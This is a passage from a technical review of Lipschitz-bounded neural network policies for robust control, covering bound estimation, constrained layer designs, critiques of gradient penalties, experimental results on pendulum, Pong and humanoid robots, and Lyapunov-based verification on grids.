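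Fazlyab and colleagues report that their bounds are almost equal to the true constant on networks trained to recognize handwritten digits. However, the program takes a lot of computing time for a deep network because it puts the input, every hidden unit and the output into one large matrix. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes severe difficulties with deep and wide networks. In *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) split the matrix condition into an equivalent set of smaller ones. This helps most with deeper networks, but the product of the norms still takes much less computation.

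### Layers with a proven bound

A designer can build the bound into a network, rather than measure it after training, by using layers whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1 for any parameter values. The whole network then has a constant of at most 1, and scaling it gives any other bound γ. Barbara and colleagues do this by multiplying both the input and the output by √γ. Ordinary gradient descent trains the free parameters, which a fixed formula turns into weights. As Brau and colleagues explain, training has to evaluate and differentiate this formula at every step, but most designs allow the final weights to be stored, so the deployed policy runs as fast as an unconstrained one.

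Spectral normalization is the simplest formula. It divides a free matrix A by its largest singular value:

W = A / ‖A‖.

Spectral normalization divides each weight matrix A by its largest singular value, ‖A‖, which sets that value to 1 and shrinks all the others by the same factor. A matrix with diagonal entries 10 and 0.1 becomes one with entries 1 and 0.01, so the second input almost disappears, and further layers like this weaken it again. As a result, the network's true Lipschitz constant tends to be far below the bound. The method takes little computation, however, because it estimates ‖A‖ by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by A and its transpose until the vector lines up with the most amplified direction. Shin, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, find that one iteration per step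 is accurate enough for training. But power iteration underestimates the norm until it converges, so the normalized matrix can have a norm slightly above 1. Proving the bound requires a more careful calculation of the norm once the weights are final.

Almost-orthogonal layers rescale each column of A separately:

W = AD, with D_ii = (Σ_j |AᵀA|_ij)^(−1/2).

The sum for column i includes the column's squared length and its overlap with every other column. This makes each diagonal entry of D⁻² − AᵀA at least as large as the combined size of the other entries in its row. A symmetric matrix with this property has no negative eigenvalues, so ‖AD‖ is at most 1. The diagonal example becomes the identity matrix, which preserves both inputs. The rule can be too strict when columns overlap. For example, three unit vectors in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another, give a layer with norm 0.87 instead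 of 1. The rule needs one matrix product and no iteration or inversion.

Orthogonal layers keep the length of every vector, so all singular values are 1. One way to obtain them is the Cayley transform. From a free square matrix P one forms S = P − Pᵀ and sets

W = (I − S)(I + S)⁻¹.

With two inputs and an off-diagonal entry s in S, the transform gives a rotation by an angle of 2 arctan s. The linear part of the network no longer loses any signal, but it also cannot reduce the influence of an irrelevant input. The transform requires a matrix inversion at every training step, which takes time roughly proportional to the cube of the layer's width. Using the transform in a convolutional network, which applies the same small filter across an image, requires working with the image's Fourier transform. Brau and colleagues note that each layer then needs a forward and an inverse Fourier transform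 even after training.

All three methods limit each weight matrix to a norm of 1. With ReLU activations, this excludes some functions that satisfy the Lipschitz bound. For example, a network with one hidden layer can't compute s|x| for any s above 1/2, however many units it has. The units that produce the slope on the right are inactive on the left, so each slope needs its own group of units, and the two groups have to share the permitted norm.

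The Sandwich layer, from Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, avoids this by treating two matrices and the activation between them as a single unit:

g(x) = √2 AᵀΨ σ(√2 Ψ⁻¹Bx + b).

Here Ψ is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers, and a version of the Cayley transform produces A and B such that AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I. The proof resembles the calculation for |x|. Between any two inputs, each hidden unit has an average slope between 0 and 1. If J is the diagonal matrix of these slopes and h = JBΔx, the factors Ψ and Ψ⁻¹ cancel and the output changes by 2Aᵀh. Multiplying out gives

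‖Δx‖² − ‖2Aᵀh‖² = ‖Δx − 2Bᵀh‖² + 4hᵀ(BΔx − h).

Neither term on the right can be negative, so the output never changes by more than the input.

With A = (1, 1)ᵀ/√2, B = (1, −1)ᵀ/√2, Ψ = I and no bias, the layer computes exactly |x|. Its two weight matrices have norms of √2, which the other methods forbid. Wang and Manchester show that Sandwich layers can represent every network that satisfies the semidefinite bound, so the designer can enforce that bound without solving a semidefinite program during training. The remaining restriction is the slack in the semidefinite bound. Each training step again requires a matrix inversion per layer.

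Another way to get orthogonal weights is to add the penalty (β/2)‖WᵀW − I‖² to the training objective, where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Brau and colleagues point out that this penalty competes with the rest of the objective, so the weights end up close to orthogonal, but orthogonality isn't guaranteed. An optimizer that moves only along the set of orthogonal matrices does guarantee it, and researchers have used this approach for very large networks.

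### Penalties that only encourage smoothness

Many robotics papers use "Lipschitz-constrained policy" for a policy with no proven bound. The usual method comes from work by Chen and colleagues (2024) on humanoid robots, and Shen, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *DAMP*, apply it to a humanoid that walks over rough ground. They add to the training loss the average of

‖∇_s log π(a|s)‖²

over states s and actions a that the robot has encountered. For a Gaussian policy with mean μ(s) and fixed standard deviation σ, averaging over the actions turns this into the sum of the squared slopes of μ, divided by σ². Doubling the noise therefore cuts the penalty to a quarter without making the mean action any smoother.

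Shin and colleagues replace the penalty with spectral normalization, mainly because the extra gradients take up memory and so limit how many simulated robots can train in parallel. They also try to derive a bound on the gradient of log π from the bound on the mean action μ. No finite bound covers every action, because this gradient grows with the distance between the sampled action and the mean. They therefore consider only actions within two standard deviations, which include about 95 per cent of samples, and obtain a bound of roughly 2/σ. This reasoning works for a single motor, but their policy drives 12, and a random 12-dimensional action lies within two standard deviations of the mean less than 2 per cent of the time. This problem does not affect the bound on μ.

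Other penalties act on the actions directly. CAPS penalizes differences between the actions at consecutive states and at artificially perturbed ones. Shen and colleagues include a related term in their reward, the squared size of a_t − 2a_{t−1} + a_{t−2}, which is large when the action changes direction abruptly. A penalty on changes over time measures only the motion that occurs, so a robot that stands still incurs none, however steeply its policy would react to a push. LipsNet builds the limit into the network, but lets it vary with the input and learns it during training, using a penalty to encourage it to stay low.

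*Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (He and Nakamura, 2026) criticizes earlier work on humanoids for softening the constraint, which makes the chosen number hard to interpret physically. Its method sets a separate limit for each direction and penalizes the policy only where its Jacobian exceeds that limit, but it still averages the penalty over sampled observations.

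A gradient penalty averaged over sampled states does not bound the policy's slope at other states, even when the penalty is exactly zero. For any number M, one can alter any trained policy in a small region containing no sampled states so that its slope there is M. The action and gradient at every sampled state stay the same, so the penalty does not change, but the Lipschitz constant is now at least M.

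The average can also hide steep slopes at sampled states. If the slope is 1 at 9,999 states and 100 at one state, the mean squared slope is about 2, the same as for a policy with slope 1.4 everywhere. Sensor errors make these gaps more serious, because an error can give the policy an observation that never occurs in normal operation, even when the true state is familiar.

Sonigra and Kumar (2026) give a good reason to use sampled penalties nonetheless. In *Dreaming Smoothly and Sample Efficiently with Gradient Penalized Latent Dynamics*, they penalize the gradients of a learned model of the environment. They argue that the global constant may come from rare or irrelevant inputs, so that a global bound restricts the network more than the task requires. A designer can also train with a penalty and then compute a bound for the finished network. The computation provides the proof, while the penalty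 only makes a low bound more likely.

### What the number refers to

Most training programs rescale observations before the network receives them. If a program divides the pendulum's angle by 0.1 radians and the network has a bound of 5, the policy's action can change by up to 50 per radian. Dividing an image's pixel values by 255 makes the bound per brightness level 255 times smaller. Some programs keep adjusting the scale during training, so the bound in physical units changes even though the network's bound is fixed.

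Scaling the output matters just as much. The policies of He and Nakamura output target joint positions, which are multiplied by a factor α, and a low-level controller with stiffness K_p converts the scaled targets into torques. The joint then behaves like a spring with stiffness of about K_p(I − αJ), where J is the derivative of the policy's output with respect to the joint positions. The physical effect of a limit on J therefore depends on α and K_p.

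For policies that choose from a list of actions, *LiST* (2026) uses the fact that dividing the scores by τ divides their Lipschitz constant by τ. This also divides the gap between the two highest scores by τ, so the certified radius of a policy that picks the highest score stays the same. Scaling can therefore give such a policy any Lipschitz bound without making it more robust.

Robot policies also often put different quantities into one vector. The observations of Shin and colleagues include body height, angles, velocities and the previous action, so their ℓ2 norm adds metres to radians. Including the previous action has a further effect, because an error in one action becomes part of the next input. Suppose that the rest of the input is off by at most ε and the network's bound is L. The action error e then satisfies

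e_{t+1}² ≤ L²(ε² + e_t²).

The error never exceeds 0.58ε when L = 0.5, but when L = 1 the bound grows to √t ε after t steps, which is 10ε after 100 steps.

If the policy receives the last k observations at once, a constant sensor error of size ε has size √k ε in the combined input, so the limit on the action error rises from Lε to L√k ε. A single faulty reading stays in the input for k steps and can disturb k actions.

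Recurrent policies, which carry a memory from step to step, can retain an error for much longer. Let the memory update have Lipschitz constant ρ with respect to the old memory and c with respect to the new observation, and let the action have constant d with respect to the memory. If ρ is below 1, observation errors of size ε change the action by at most dcε / (1 − ρ). With c = d = 1 and ρ = 0.9, this is 10ε. If ρ is 1 or more, these constants give no bound that holds for all time. The policy in *DAMP* is recurrent, but the penalty as Shen and colleagues write it includes only the gradient with respect to the current state, so it does not measure the effect of past errors held in the memory.

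### Enforced bounds in large networks

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have no Lipschitz constant in their standard form. Their attention layers compute weighted averages of the inputs, with weights that depend on products of those inputs. A small change in one input shifts the weights, and the effect on the average grows without limit as the inputs get larger. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains that the slope of their layer normalization is also unbounded, because it divides by the standard deviation of its input, which can approach zero.

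Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, removed layer normalization and rescaled attention so that it has a Lipschitz bound as long as its inputs are bounded. They also replaced the usual shortcut around each block, x + block(x), with a weighted average of x and block(x). When each block has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the usual sum can double the network's bound at every layer, whereas the average keeps it at 1.

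One approach limits the weights by combining several methods with an optimizer called Muon, whose updates have a known maximum spectral norm. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, a matrix of norm w has norm at most w(1 − λη) + η after each step. If its norm starts below 1/λ, it therefore never exceeds 1/λ. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) uses a similar limit to bound whole networks, with a small allowance for Muon's approximations.

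In a small test on images, two networks with bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8 reached the same 45 per cent accuracy, so a lower bound need not reduce accuracy. A transformer with about 2 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare's text, also did well with a bound below 2. At 145 million parameters and on internet text, the loss of accuracy was large. The table gives the share of next tokens (words or parts of words) that each text model predicted correctly. It also includes two much larger image classifiers from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026).

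| Source | Task | Parameters | Enforced bound | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newhouse and colleagues | Internet text | 145 million | 10 | 21.2% |
| Newhouse and colleagues | Internet text | 145 million | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| Newhouse and colleagues | Internet text | 145 million | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |
| Hu and colleagues | ImageNet photographs | 1 billion | 1 | 55.9% |
| Hu and colleagues | ImageNet photographs | 2 billion | 1 | 57.0% |

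An unconstrained text model reached 39.4 per cent with a quarter of the training data that the model with the bound of 10²⁶⁴ needed. A bound that large guarantees nothing in practice. It is so large because the calculation combines the worst case for every layer, and these cannot all occur together. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest internal value was 160 in the constrained model and 148,480 in the unconstrained one, so limiting the weights had an effect that the bound does not reflect.

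Hu and colleagues use neither attention nor ordinary convolutions. Their network mixes information between neighbouring parts of an image by shifting some of the data horizontally or vertically, which preserves its ℓ2 norm exactly. They prove that no other single-channel convolution does this. The optimizer keeps all weight matrices orthogonal by moving along the set of orthogonal matrices, and the program corrects accumulated rounding errors once per pass through the data. In place of ReLU, the network takes the absolute value of some channels and leaves the rest unchanged, which also preserves the norm.

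The network with 2 billion parameters classified 57.0 per cent of the photographs correctly. Its certified accuracy, the share of photographs it classified correctly with a proof that no change of ℓ2 size up to 36/255 could alter the answer, was 41.2 per cent. The best earlier network trained on the same data had 86 million parameters and reached 49.3 per cent accuracy and 37.6 per cent certified accuracy. A version of the new network trained for changes of size up to 1 had a certified accuracy of only 22.4 per cent at that size. The billion-parameter model took 8.9 minutes per pass through the data on eight processors, compared with 10.5 minutes for the earlier network, so size and training time no longer rule out a Lipschitz bound of 1.

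Attention remains the obstacle to bounding the Lipschitz constant of a transformer. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) describes recent work on an attention layer with a Lipschitz constant of 1, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

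## What have experiments with Lipschitz-constrained policies found?

The networks in most control experiments are far smaller than these text and image models. For example, Barbara and colleagues use pendulum policies with four Sandwich layers of 21 units each. As far as they know, their study is the first to compare different Lipschitz layers in reinforcement learning with neural networks. It covers two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and playing Atari Pong.

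### Swinging up a pendulum

The pendulum starts in a random state, and a motor with a maximum torque of 1 N·m has to swing it upright and hold it there. The penalty at each step is ψ² + 0.1ω² + 0.001u², so most of it comes from being far from upright (ψ) or moving fast (ω). Barbara and colleagues trained ten unconstrained networks, plus ten Sandwich networks for each of several Lipschitz bounds, and tested them on 1,024 simulated pendulums. They tuned the training settings for the unconstrained network and reused them for the Sandwich networks, which if anything favours the unconstrained network.

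Without interference, a policy with a Lipschitz bound of 4 did almost as well as an unconstrained one, with a total reward of −157 against −153. When observations reached the policy 0.1 seconds late, the constrained policy could still hold the pendulum upright, but the unconstrained one could not. The result was the same when an attacker altered each observation by up to 0.11 in the ℓ2 norm, although the constrained policy let the pendulum sway slightly.

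The bound explains part of this. With a Lipschitz constant of at most 4, an observation error of 0.11 changes the torque by at most 0.44 N·m, less than a quarter of the motor's range from −1 to +1. The unconstrained policy has sharp switching boundaries, so the same error can reverse the motor completely. A delay acts like an observation error equal in size to the distance the state moves during the delay. Near the upright position the pendulum moves slowly, so this error is small and the bound limits its effect too.

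However, the bound does not prove that the pendulum stays up with a torque error of 0.44. The evidence for that is that the attacks failed. They were fairly strong, because the simulator is differentiable and the attacker could use gradient descent to search for the sequence of errors that reduced the total reward most. But gradient descent can miss the worst sequence, and the attacker planned only 50 time steps at a time, so a better attack might succeed.

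Robustness to delays and attacks declined steadily as the Lipschitz bound increased. At a bound of 3, the lowest tested, the policies performed worse even without delays or attacks. The best swing-up policy switches its torque abruptly, so a very low bound may exclude every good policy.

### Comparing layers on Pong

In Pong, the policy receives images of the game and chooses how to move its paddle. The final score ranges from −21 to 21. Barbara and colleagues trained an unconstrained convolutional network and constrained networks with four types of layer, each with Lipschitz bounds of 5, 10, 20, 60 and 100. They repeated each training run from four random starting points and tested every policy in 20 games.

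They then looked for the smallest disturbance that made each policy lose on average. Some disturbances were random noise. Others were attacks that searched for the change to each image that most affected the network's output, under a limit on the change's ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm. The attacks could not search directly for the changes that would lower the score the most, because the game is not differentiable.

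| Layers | Enforced bound | Estimated constant | Score without attack | Noise needed to win | ℓ2 attack needed | ℓ∞ attack needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | none | 738 | 20.1 | 18.7 | 19.5 | 0.38 |
| Spectral normalization | 20 | 6.05 | −18.7 | – | – | – |
| Spectral normalization | 100 | 42.4 | 14.8 | 21.5 | 21.3 | 0.49 |
| Cayley | 10 | 8.99 | 17.8 | 28.7 | 154 | 1.59 |
| Sandwich | 10 | 6.90 | 19.5 | 35.0 | over 200 | 2.08 |
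| Sandwich | 100 | 42.5 | 20.2 | 20.1 | 43.3 | 0.63 |

A Sandwich network with a Lipschitz bound of 10 scored almost as well as the unconstrained network, and an ℓ2 attack had to be more than ten times as large to beat it. It also tolerated slightly less than twice as much random noise as the unconstrained network. The successful ℓ2 attacks tended to hide the puck and make the opponent's paddle appear in the wrong place.

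The type of layer mattered at least as much as the bound. At a bound of 10, replacing spectral normalization with Sandwich layers raised the score from −19.4 to 19.5. Raising the bound of a Sandwich network from 10 to 100 added only 0.7 points. With bounds of 20 or less, neither spectral normalization nor almost-orthogonal layers produced a winning policy.

Barbara and colleagues suggest that these two types of layer allow only very smooth policies, none of which play well. The estimated Lipschitz constants partly support this, since the spectrally normalized network with a bound of 20 had an estimated constant of less than a third of that bound. But smoothness cannot be the whole explanation, because a Sandwich network with a bound of 5 had an even lower estimated constant, 4.16, and scored 17.5. A policy that smooth can therefore play well, and the spectrally normalized network either cannot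 represent such a policy or did not learn one.

Sandwich layers can represent functions that networks with spectral normalization or Cayley layers cannot. At a Lipschitz bound of 10, the Cayley networks had Lipschitz constants closer to the bound than the Sandwich networks, but the Cayley networks scored lower and were easier to attack. The range of functions a network can represent therefore seems to matter more than how close its Lipschitz constant is to the bound.

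Slow training may explain some of the difference. Networks with spectral normalization or almost-orthogonal layers learned much more slowly than the unconstrained network, and all of them used settings designed for unconstrained networks. Longer training or different settings might have reduced the difference.

The attack sizes in the table are upper limits on how much each policy can withstand, because a better attack might succeed with a smaller change. The entry "over 200" means that none of the attacks tried was large enough to succeed. Barbara and colleagues did not calculate the radius within which the policy's choice provably stays the same. That radius depends on the gap between the best and second-best scores as well as on the Lipschitz constant, which may be why two networks with estimated constants of about 42 differed by a factor of two in the size of ℓ2 attack needed to defeat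 them.

### Humanoid robots

Studies of humanoid robots instead use Lipschitz constraints to make motion smoother. Simulators often assume that motors respond instantly, so policies learn to change the torque very quickly, which makes a real robot vibrate. Designers usually discourage these rapid changes by adding reward terms for smooth motion, but the terms need careful tuning. Chen and colleagues (2024) replaced them with the gradient penalty described in the previous section.

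Shin and colleagues compared that penalty with spectral normalization, smoothness rewards and no smoothing on TOCABI, a 1.8-metre, 100-kilogram humanoid robot. The policies set the torques of 12 leg joints 250 times a second while the robot imitated recorded walking and followed velocity commands. The researchers trained each kind of policy from three random starting points.

In simulation, spectral normalization reduced the average torque change between steps from 27.4 to 9.3 N·m, and the gradient penalty reduced it to 9.8. Smoothness rewards reduced it only to 18.3. The robot followed its commands about equally well in every case. The researchers controlled the bound by scaling the network's last layer. A factor of 1 left the torque change at 21.3, and a factor of 0.2 gave the best result. At 0.1 the policy failed to learn, so here too the bound could be made too tight.

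On the real robot, the policies without smoothing vibrated and could not walk. The others walked for the full five seconds of each test. The table lists the average torque change, followed by the tracking error, which is the squared difference between the commanded and actual velocities.

| Method | Forward at 0.25 m/s | Turning at 0.4 rad/s | Forward at 0.1 m/s, turning at 0.2 rad/s |
|---|---|---|---|
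| Smoothness rewards | 13.7; 0.018 | 10.7; 0.012 | 12.3; 0.023 |
| Gradient penalty | 16.3; 0.016 | 4.5; 0.006 | 5.7; 0.037 |
| Spectral normalization | 7.4; 0.032 | 3.5; 0.015 | 6.0; 0.055 |

Shin and colleagues saw small oscillations with the smoothness rewards and none with either Lipschitz method. But spectral normalization had the largest tracking error in every test. In the last test, its error was 0.055, slightly more than the 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05 that a robot standing still would have had. The robot may still have followed the command, because the body's velocity fluctuates within every step. With spectral normalization, the joints also moved 22 to 40 per cent more slowly than with the gradient penalty. Slower movement itself reduces torque changes and energy use, so the table's results don't distinguish smoother control from less movement.

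Spectral normalization also needed less graphics memory than the gradient penalty, 12.1 gigabytes compared with 19.0. This left room to increase the number of simulated robots from 4,096 to 8,192, which improved training. Spectral normalization was therefore adequate for walking, even though it did so badly on Pong. The bounds in the two studies have different units, so it is unclear whether the walking policies had the stricter limit.

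The real-robot tests varied only the commanded velocity, so they provide little evidence of how the robot would recover from a push. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated measurements could not always predict vibration and that they had to test on hardware. Policies without smoothing could not walk on the real robot, even though their average joint acceleration in simulation was less than 10% higher than that of policies with spectral normalization.

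### Setting the stiffness of a humanoid

A robot that works near people should often give way when pushed. He and Nakamura show that tightening an ordinary Lipschitz bound doesn't achieve this. Each joint of their robot acts like a spring with stiffness K_p(1 − αJ), where K_p is the stiffness of the low-level controller, J is the policy's slope with respect to the joint's position, and α is 0.25.

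If the policy ignores the joint's position, J is zero and the stiffness is K_p. To halve the stiffness, J must be 2, which moves the target in the same direction as the push. A tight limit on J therefore keeps the stiffness close to K_p.

He and Nakamura limit the stiffness itself, separately in each direction. In one setting, the limits for the robot's centre of mass are 200 N/m horizontally and 20,000 N/m vertically. The training program uses the geometry of the robot's legs to convert these into a limit for the joints, then penalizes the policy wherever it exceeds that limit. However, the conversion is inconsistent. For a single joint with a maximum stiffness of K, the formula requires a stiffness below √K, so a limit of 100 becomes 10.

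The researchers tested the method on the Unitree G1 humanoid, first in simulation. With a 40-newton load on one hand, a stiffness limit of 1,000 N/m gave a measured stiffness of about 1,000, but a limit of 200 gave about 400, twice what was specified. In another test, the robot stepped on the spot while the researchers checked its stiffness in randomly chosen directions. The stiffness stayed within the limit under the new method but repeatedly exceeded it when the policy had only a single Lipschitz limit. A third test, a short push to the pelvis, is hard to interpret because the text and the figure caption differ on which setting let the robot return to its original position.

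He and Nakamura also measured jitter, the average size of the third derivative over time, in 1,024 simulated walks. Jitter in the actions fell from 4.13 without a Lipschitz penalty to 3.52 with a single limit, and to between 3.03 and 3.19 with directional limits. The policies with penalties also used about a third less energy. But the joints moved less smoothly by this measure, as jitter in their velocities rose from 1.68 without a penalty to 1.74 with a single limit and as much as 2.03 with directional limits.

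The researchers tied a 2.5-kilogram weight to one of the real robot's hands and dropped the weight. The hand settled in 1.2 seconds with the directional method and 2.4 seconds without a Lipschitz penalty. When the robot stepped on foam pads, the directional method roughly halved the fluctuations in its rotation and reduced those in its acceleration by a fifth.

Both hardware tests used a weak baseline, which He and Nakamura made by taking an existing training method, removing its penalty on jittery actions and cutting its other smoothness rewards to a tenth. They did not test a policy with the same Lipschitz limit in every direction on the real robot, so the experiments do not show whether the directional limits caused the improvement.

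Shen and colleagues used the gradient penalty on a smaller humanoid, which completed a 100-metre obstacle course at the World Humanoid Robot Games in 2025. A policy trained with the penalty can therefore handle difficult terrain. They tested their system without several of its other components but never without the penalty, so it is unclear whether the penalty helped.

### Smoothing the value function

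In *Explicit Lipschitz Value Estimation Enhances Policy Robustness Against Perturbation*, Chen, Liu and Katz (2024) smooth the network that predicts the return of each action, whereas the experiments above constrained the policy. They want policies that still work when the dynamics differ from the simulation, such as when the robot's mass or the floor's friction changes, rather than when the observations contain errors.

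Chen, Liu and Katz's method trains against a disturbance that can shift the next state by a small amount ε. At each update, it takes one step of size ε in the direction that most reduces the predicted return and uses the prediction at that worse state as its training target. An earlier method estimated this prediction from the slope at the original state, but that estimate can be very inaccurate early in training. The new method also penalizes the difference between the predictions at the original and shifted states.

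Researchers trained four policies per method on each of four simulated robots and tested them with 121 combinations of mass and friction. To measure robustness, they took the lowest average reward within each of several ranges around the normal settings, then averaged these minimums.

| Robot | Standard training | Earlier robust method | With smoothed value function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,308 | 3,485 | 3,602 |
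| HalfCheetah | 6,619 | 6,809 | 6,041 |
| Walker2d | 2,924 | 2,781 | 3,649 |
| Hopper | 1,266 | 1,426 | 1,943 |

The smoothed value function did best on three robots and worst on HalfCheetah. With only four training runs per method, most differences were not statistically significant. The clearest improvement over standard training was on Hopper, where it was significant at the 1 per cent level. Additional tests on Hopper suggest that the penalty matters, because without it the method sometimes did no better than the earlier one.

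A smooth value function does not guarantee a smooth policy. Suppose the predicted return is xa, where the state x and the action a both lie between −1 and 1. Its slope with respect to the state is never more than 1. But the best action is −1 for every negative x and +1 for every positive x, so the policy jumps at x = 0. These results therefore concern robustness to changed dynamics and are not evidence about policies with a low Lipschitz constant.

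### Pruning

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero, usually to make the network smaller. Pedley and colleagues prove that this can't raise a particular upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. For each layer, they take the smaller of two quantities, the square root of the sum of squared weights and the geometric mean of the largest absolute row sum and column sum. The bound is the product of these values over all layers. Setting a weight to zero can't increase either quantity, so it can't increase the bound.

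Pruning can still raise the true Lipschitz constant. For example, a network with two hidden units that computes 5ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x) has a constant of 1, because the expression equals ReLU(x). Pruning the weight −4 leaves 5ReLU(x), which has a constant of 5, while the upper bound of Pedley and colleagues falls from about 9.1 to 7.1. The title of their paper, *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, is therefore true of the guarantee but not always of the policy. They also note that if training continues after pruning, the remaining weights can grow and raise the bound again.

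They pruned policies during training on the simulated robots Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. They also trained some of these policies with a penalty from Zhang and colleagues that discourages large changes in the action distribution under attack. The test attacks included one designed to change the actions as much as possible and another designed to reduce the predicted return. Moderate pruning raised what they call certified robustness by up to 25 per cent and kept at least 95 per cent of the original reward when there was no attack. Removing more weights eventually reduces performance too much.

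### Comparison with adversarial training

Adversarial training, which exposes a policy to attacks while it learns, is the main alternative to a Lipschitz constraint, but few of these experiments compare the two. Barbara and colleagues did not include an adversarially trained policy and leave open whether Lipschitz networks could reduce the need for such training. Pedley and colleagues treat pruning as an addition to the penalty against attacks. Chen, Liu and Katz include simulated disturbances in their method.

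The closest comparison comes from *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, which trains policies to imitate 100 recorded expert runs. Its Lipschitz method gives each layer an adjustable limit on its Lipschitz constant in the ℓ∞ norm. The product of these limits is a proven bound on the whole network's Lipschitz constant, but only a penalty pushes that bound towards the designer's target.

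The alternative, SR²L, trains a second network to find observation errors that change the policy's action as much as possible, then trains the policy to reduce those changes. The tests used random noise, errors generated by such a network, and an attack aimed at reducing future reward. The table gives each policy's average reward under whichever of these lowered it most. The errors were at most 0.10 for CartPole, a cart that balances a pole, and 0.03 for the three simulated robots.

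| Task | Lipschitz target | Plain imitation | Lipschitz method | SR²L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 50 | 889 | 1,094 | 873 |
| Walker2d | 30 | 1,394 | 2,268 | 1,379 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 2,348 | 3,548 | 2,430 |
| CartPole | 10 | 186 | 207 | 177 |

The Lipschitz method was the most robust on every task, and its reward without attacks was within about 2 per cent of plain imitation's. But results varied widely between episodes. On Walker2d, the standard deviation under attack was 1,689, about three quarters of the average reward.

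The paper also proves a limit on the loss of reward, but the proof does not cover the three robots. For policies without randomness, it assumes that the probability distribution of the next state changes gradually in total variation distance. In a deterministic simulator, two different next states are at the maximum distance of 1 however close together they are, so no finite constant satisfies the assumption. The evidence for robustness on these robots is again that particular attacks failed to do more damage.

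The comparison with SR²L was also unequal. The researchers used a different Lipschitz target for each task but kept the weight of the SR²L penalty at 0.1 throughout, and tuning this weight might have improved SR²L's results. SR²L is also a limited form of adversarial training, since it discourages changes in the action whether or not they reduce the reward. A policy trained under attack could learn which changes are harmful, but none of these studies compares such a policy with a Lipschitz-constrained one.

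## How does a Lyapunov function turn checks at finitely many states into a guarantee?

Unlike the experiments above, a Lyapunov function v can support a proof for every starting state in a region. A computer can evaluate v at only finitely many of these states, so the proof uses Lipschitz bounds on the policy and the dynamics to cover the states in between. The argument is simplest when the designer knows the dynamics f. The next section replaces f with a model learned from data.

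### Why the theorem holds

By the theorem from the first section, the level set V(c) is a region of attraction if v falls at every state in it except the goal. The state cannot leave V(c), because v never rises back to c.

Convergence is harder to prove, because v could keep falling and still level off above zero. Bof, Carli and Schenato (2018), in *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems*, rule this out by contradiction. If v levelled off at some b above zero, the whole trajectory would lie among the states where v is between b and c. If V(c) is closed and bounded, so is this smaller set, and it does not contain the goal. The decrease v(x) − v(f(x, π(x))) is continuous and positive throughout the set, so it has a smallest value γ above zero. Then v would drop by at least γ at every step and eventually fall below b, which is a contradiction. So v tends to zero, and the state tends to the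 goal.

This argument needs a continuous closed loop. Take the simplified pendulum x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t + u_t, without its torque limit, and a policy that applies −0.7x up to a lean of 1 but pushes back with 0.5 less torque beyond that. For x above 1, the next lean is 0.5x + 0.5, which is smaller than x, so v = |x| falls at every nonzero state. But a pendulum that starts at 2 moves to 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on, approaching 1 rather than 0. A Lipschitz bound excludes this policy because the policy's action jumps at 1. Bobiti and Lazar (2016), in *Sampling-based verification of Lyapunov's inequality for piecewise continuous nonlinear systems*, allow jumps but require a stronger decrease, in which v at the next state is at most ρ(v(x)) for a continuous function ρ with ρ(s) < s for every positive s. The example fails this test because the decrease shrinks to zero as the lean approaches 1 from above.

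A system that moves in steps can also jump over the edge of the region where the designer has checked v. In continuous time the state must cross the edge to leave, so a designer can set c to the smallest value of v on the edge. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (2023) points out that this rule fails in discrete time. Suppose v equals |x| in the checked region, from −2 to 2, but dips to 1.5 at x = −2.5. A jump from 1.9 to −2.5 lowers v but lands where nobody has checked that v keeps decreasing. The theorem avoids this problem by requiring v to decrease on all of V(c), including any separate piece outside the checked region.

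Bof and colleagues overlook this point in their proof. They consider only the part of a level set inside a ball and conclude from the decrease alone that the state stays there. Their theorem is still correct because the closed loop is continuous, so one can choose c small enough that no state in that part leaves the ball in one step. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on software that proves properties of neural networks, starts from a set that the system never leaves and uses a level set to obtain one.

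### From grid points to every state

Lay a grid over the region so that every state x lies within τ of some grid point y, in the ℓ1 norm. The computer finds out how much v falls at y. To see how different the result could be at x, follow the difference between the two states through one step of the closed loop:

| Quantity | Largest difference between x and y |
|---|---|
| State | τ |
| Action | L_π τ |
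| State and action together | (1 + L_π) τ |
| Next state | L_f (1 + L_π) τ |
| v at the next state | L_v L_f (1 + L_π) τ |
| v at the present state | L_v τ |

L_v is the Lipschitz constant of v. The change in v over one step is the difference between the quantities in the last two rows, so between x and y it varies by at most L_Δv τ, where

L_Δv = L_v L_f (L_π + 1) + L_v.

If v falls by more than L_Δv τ at y, it must therefore fall at x. This is Theorem 2 of Berkenkamp and colleagues for the case of known dynamics. It replaces the decrease condition at infinitely many states with a stricter condition at the grid points:

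v(f(y, π(y))) < v(y) − L_Δv τ.

The second row includes the policy's bound because the policy may choose a different action at x than at y. Without that bound, the action at x could be anything, and we could conclude nothing about x from a check at y, however close the two states are. L_v and L_π can be proven, but L_f is still an assumption.

Berkenkamp and colleagues apply the check to the grid points inside V(c). Strictly, this can leave some states near the edge uncovered, because the grid point nearest to a state just inside V(c) may lie just outside it. Checking every grid point with v up to c + L_v τ covers those states too.

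### The check on the simplified pendulum

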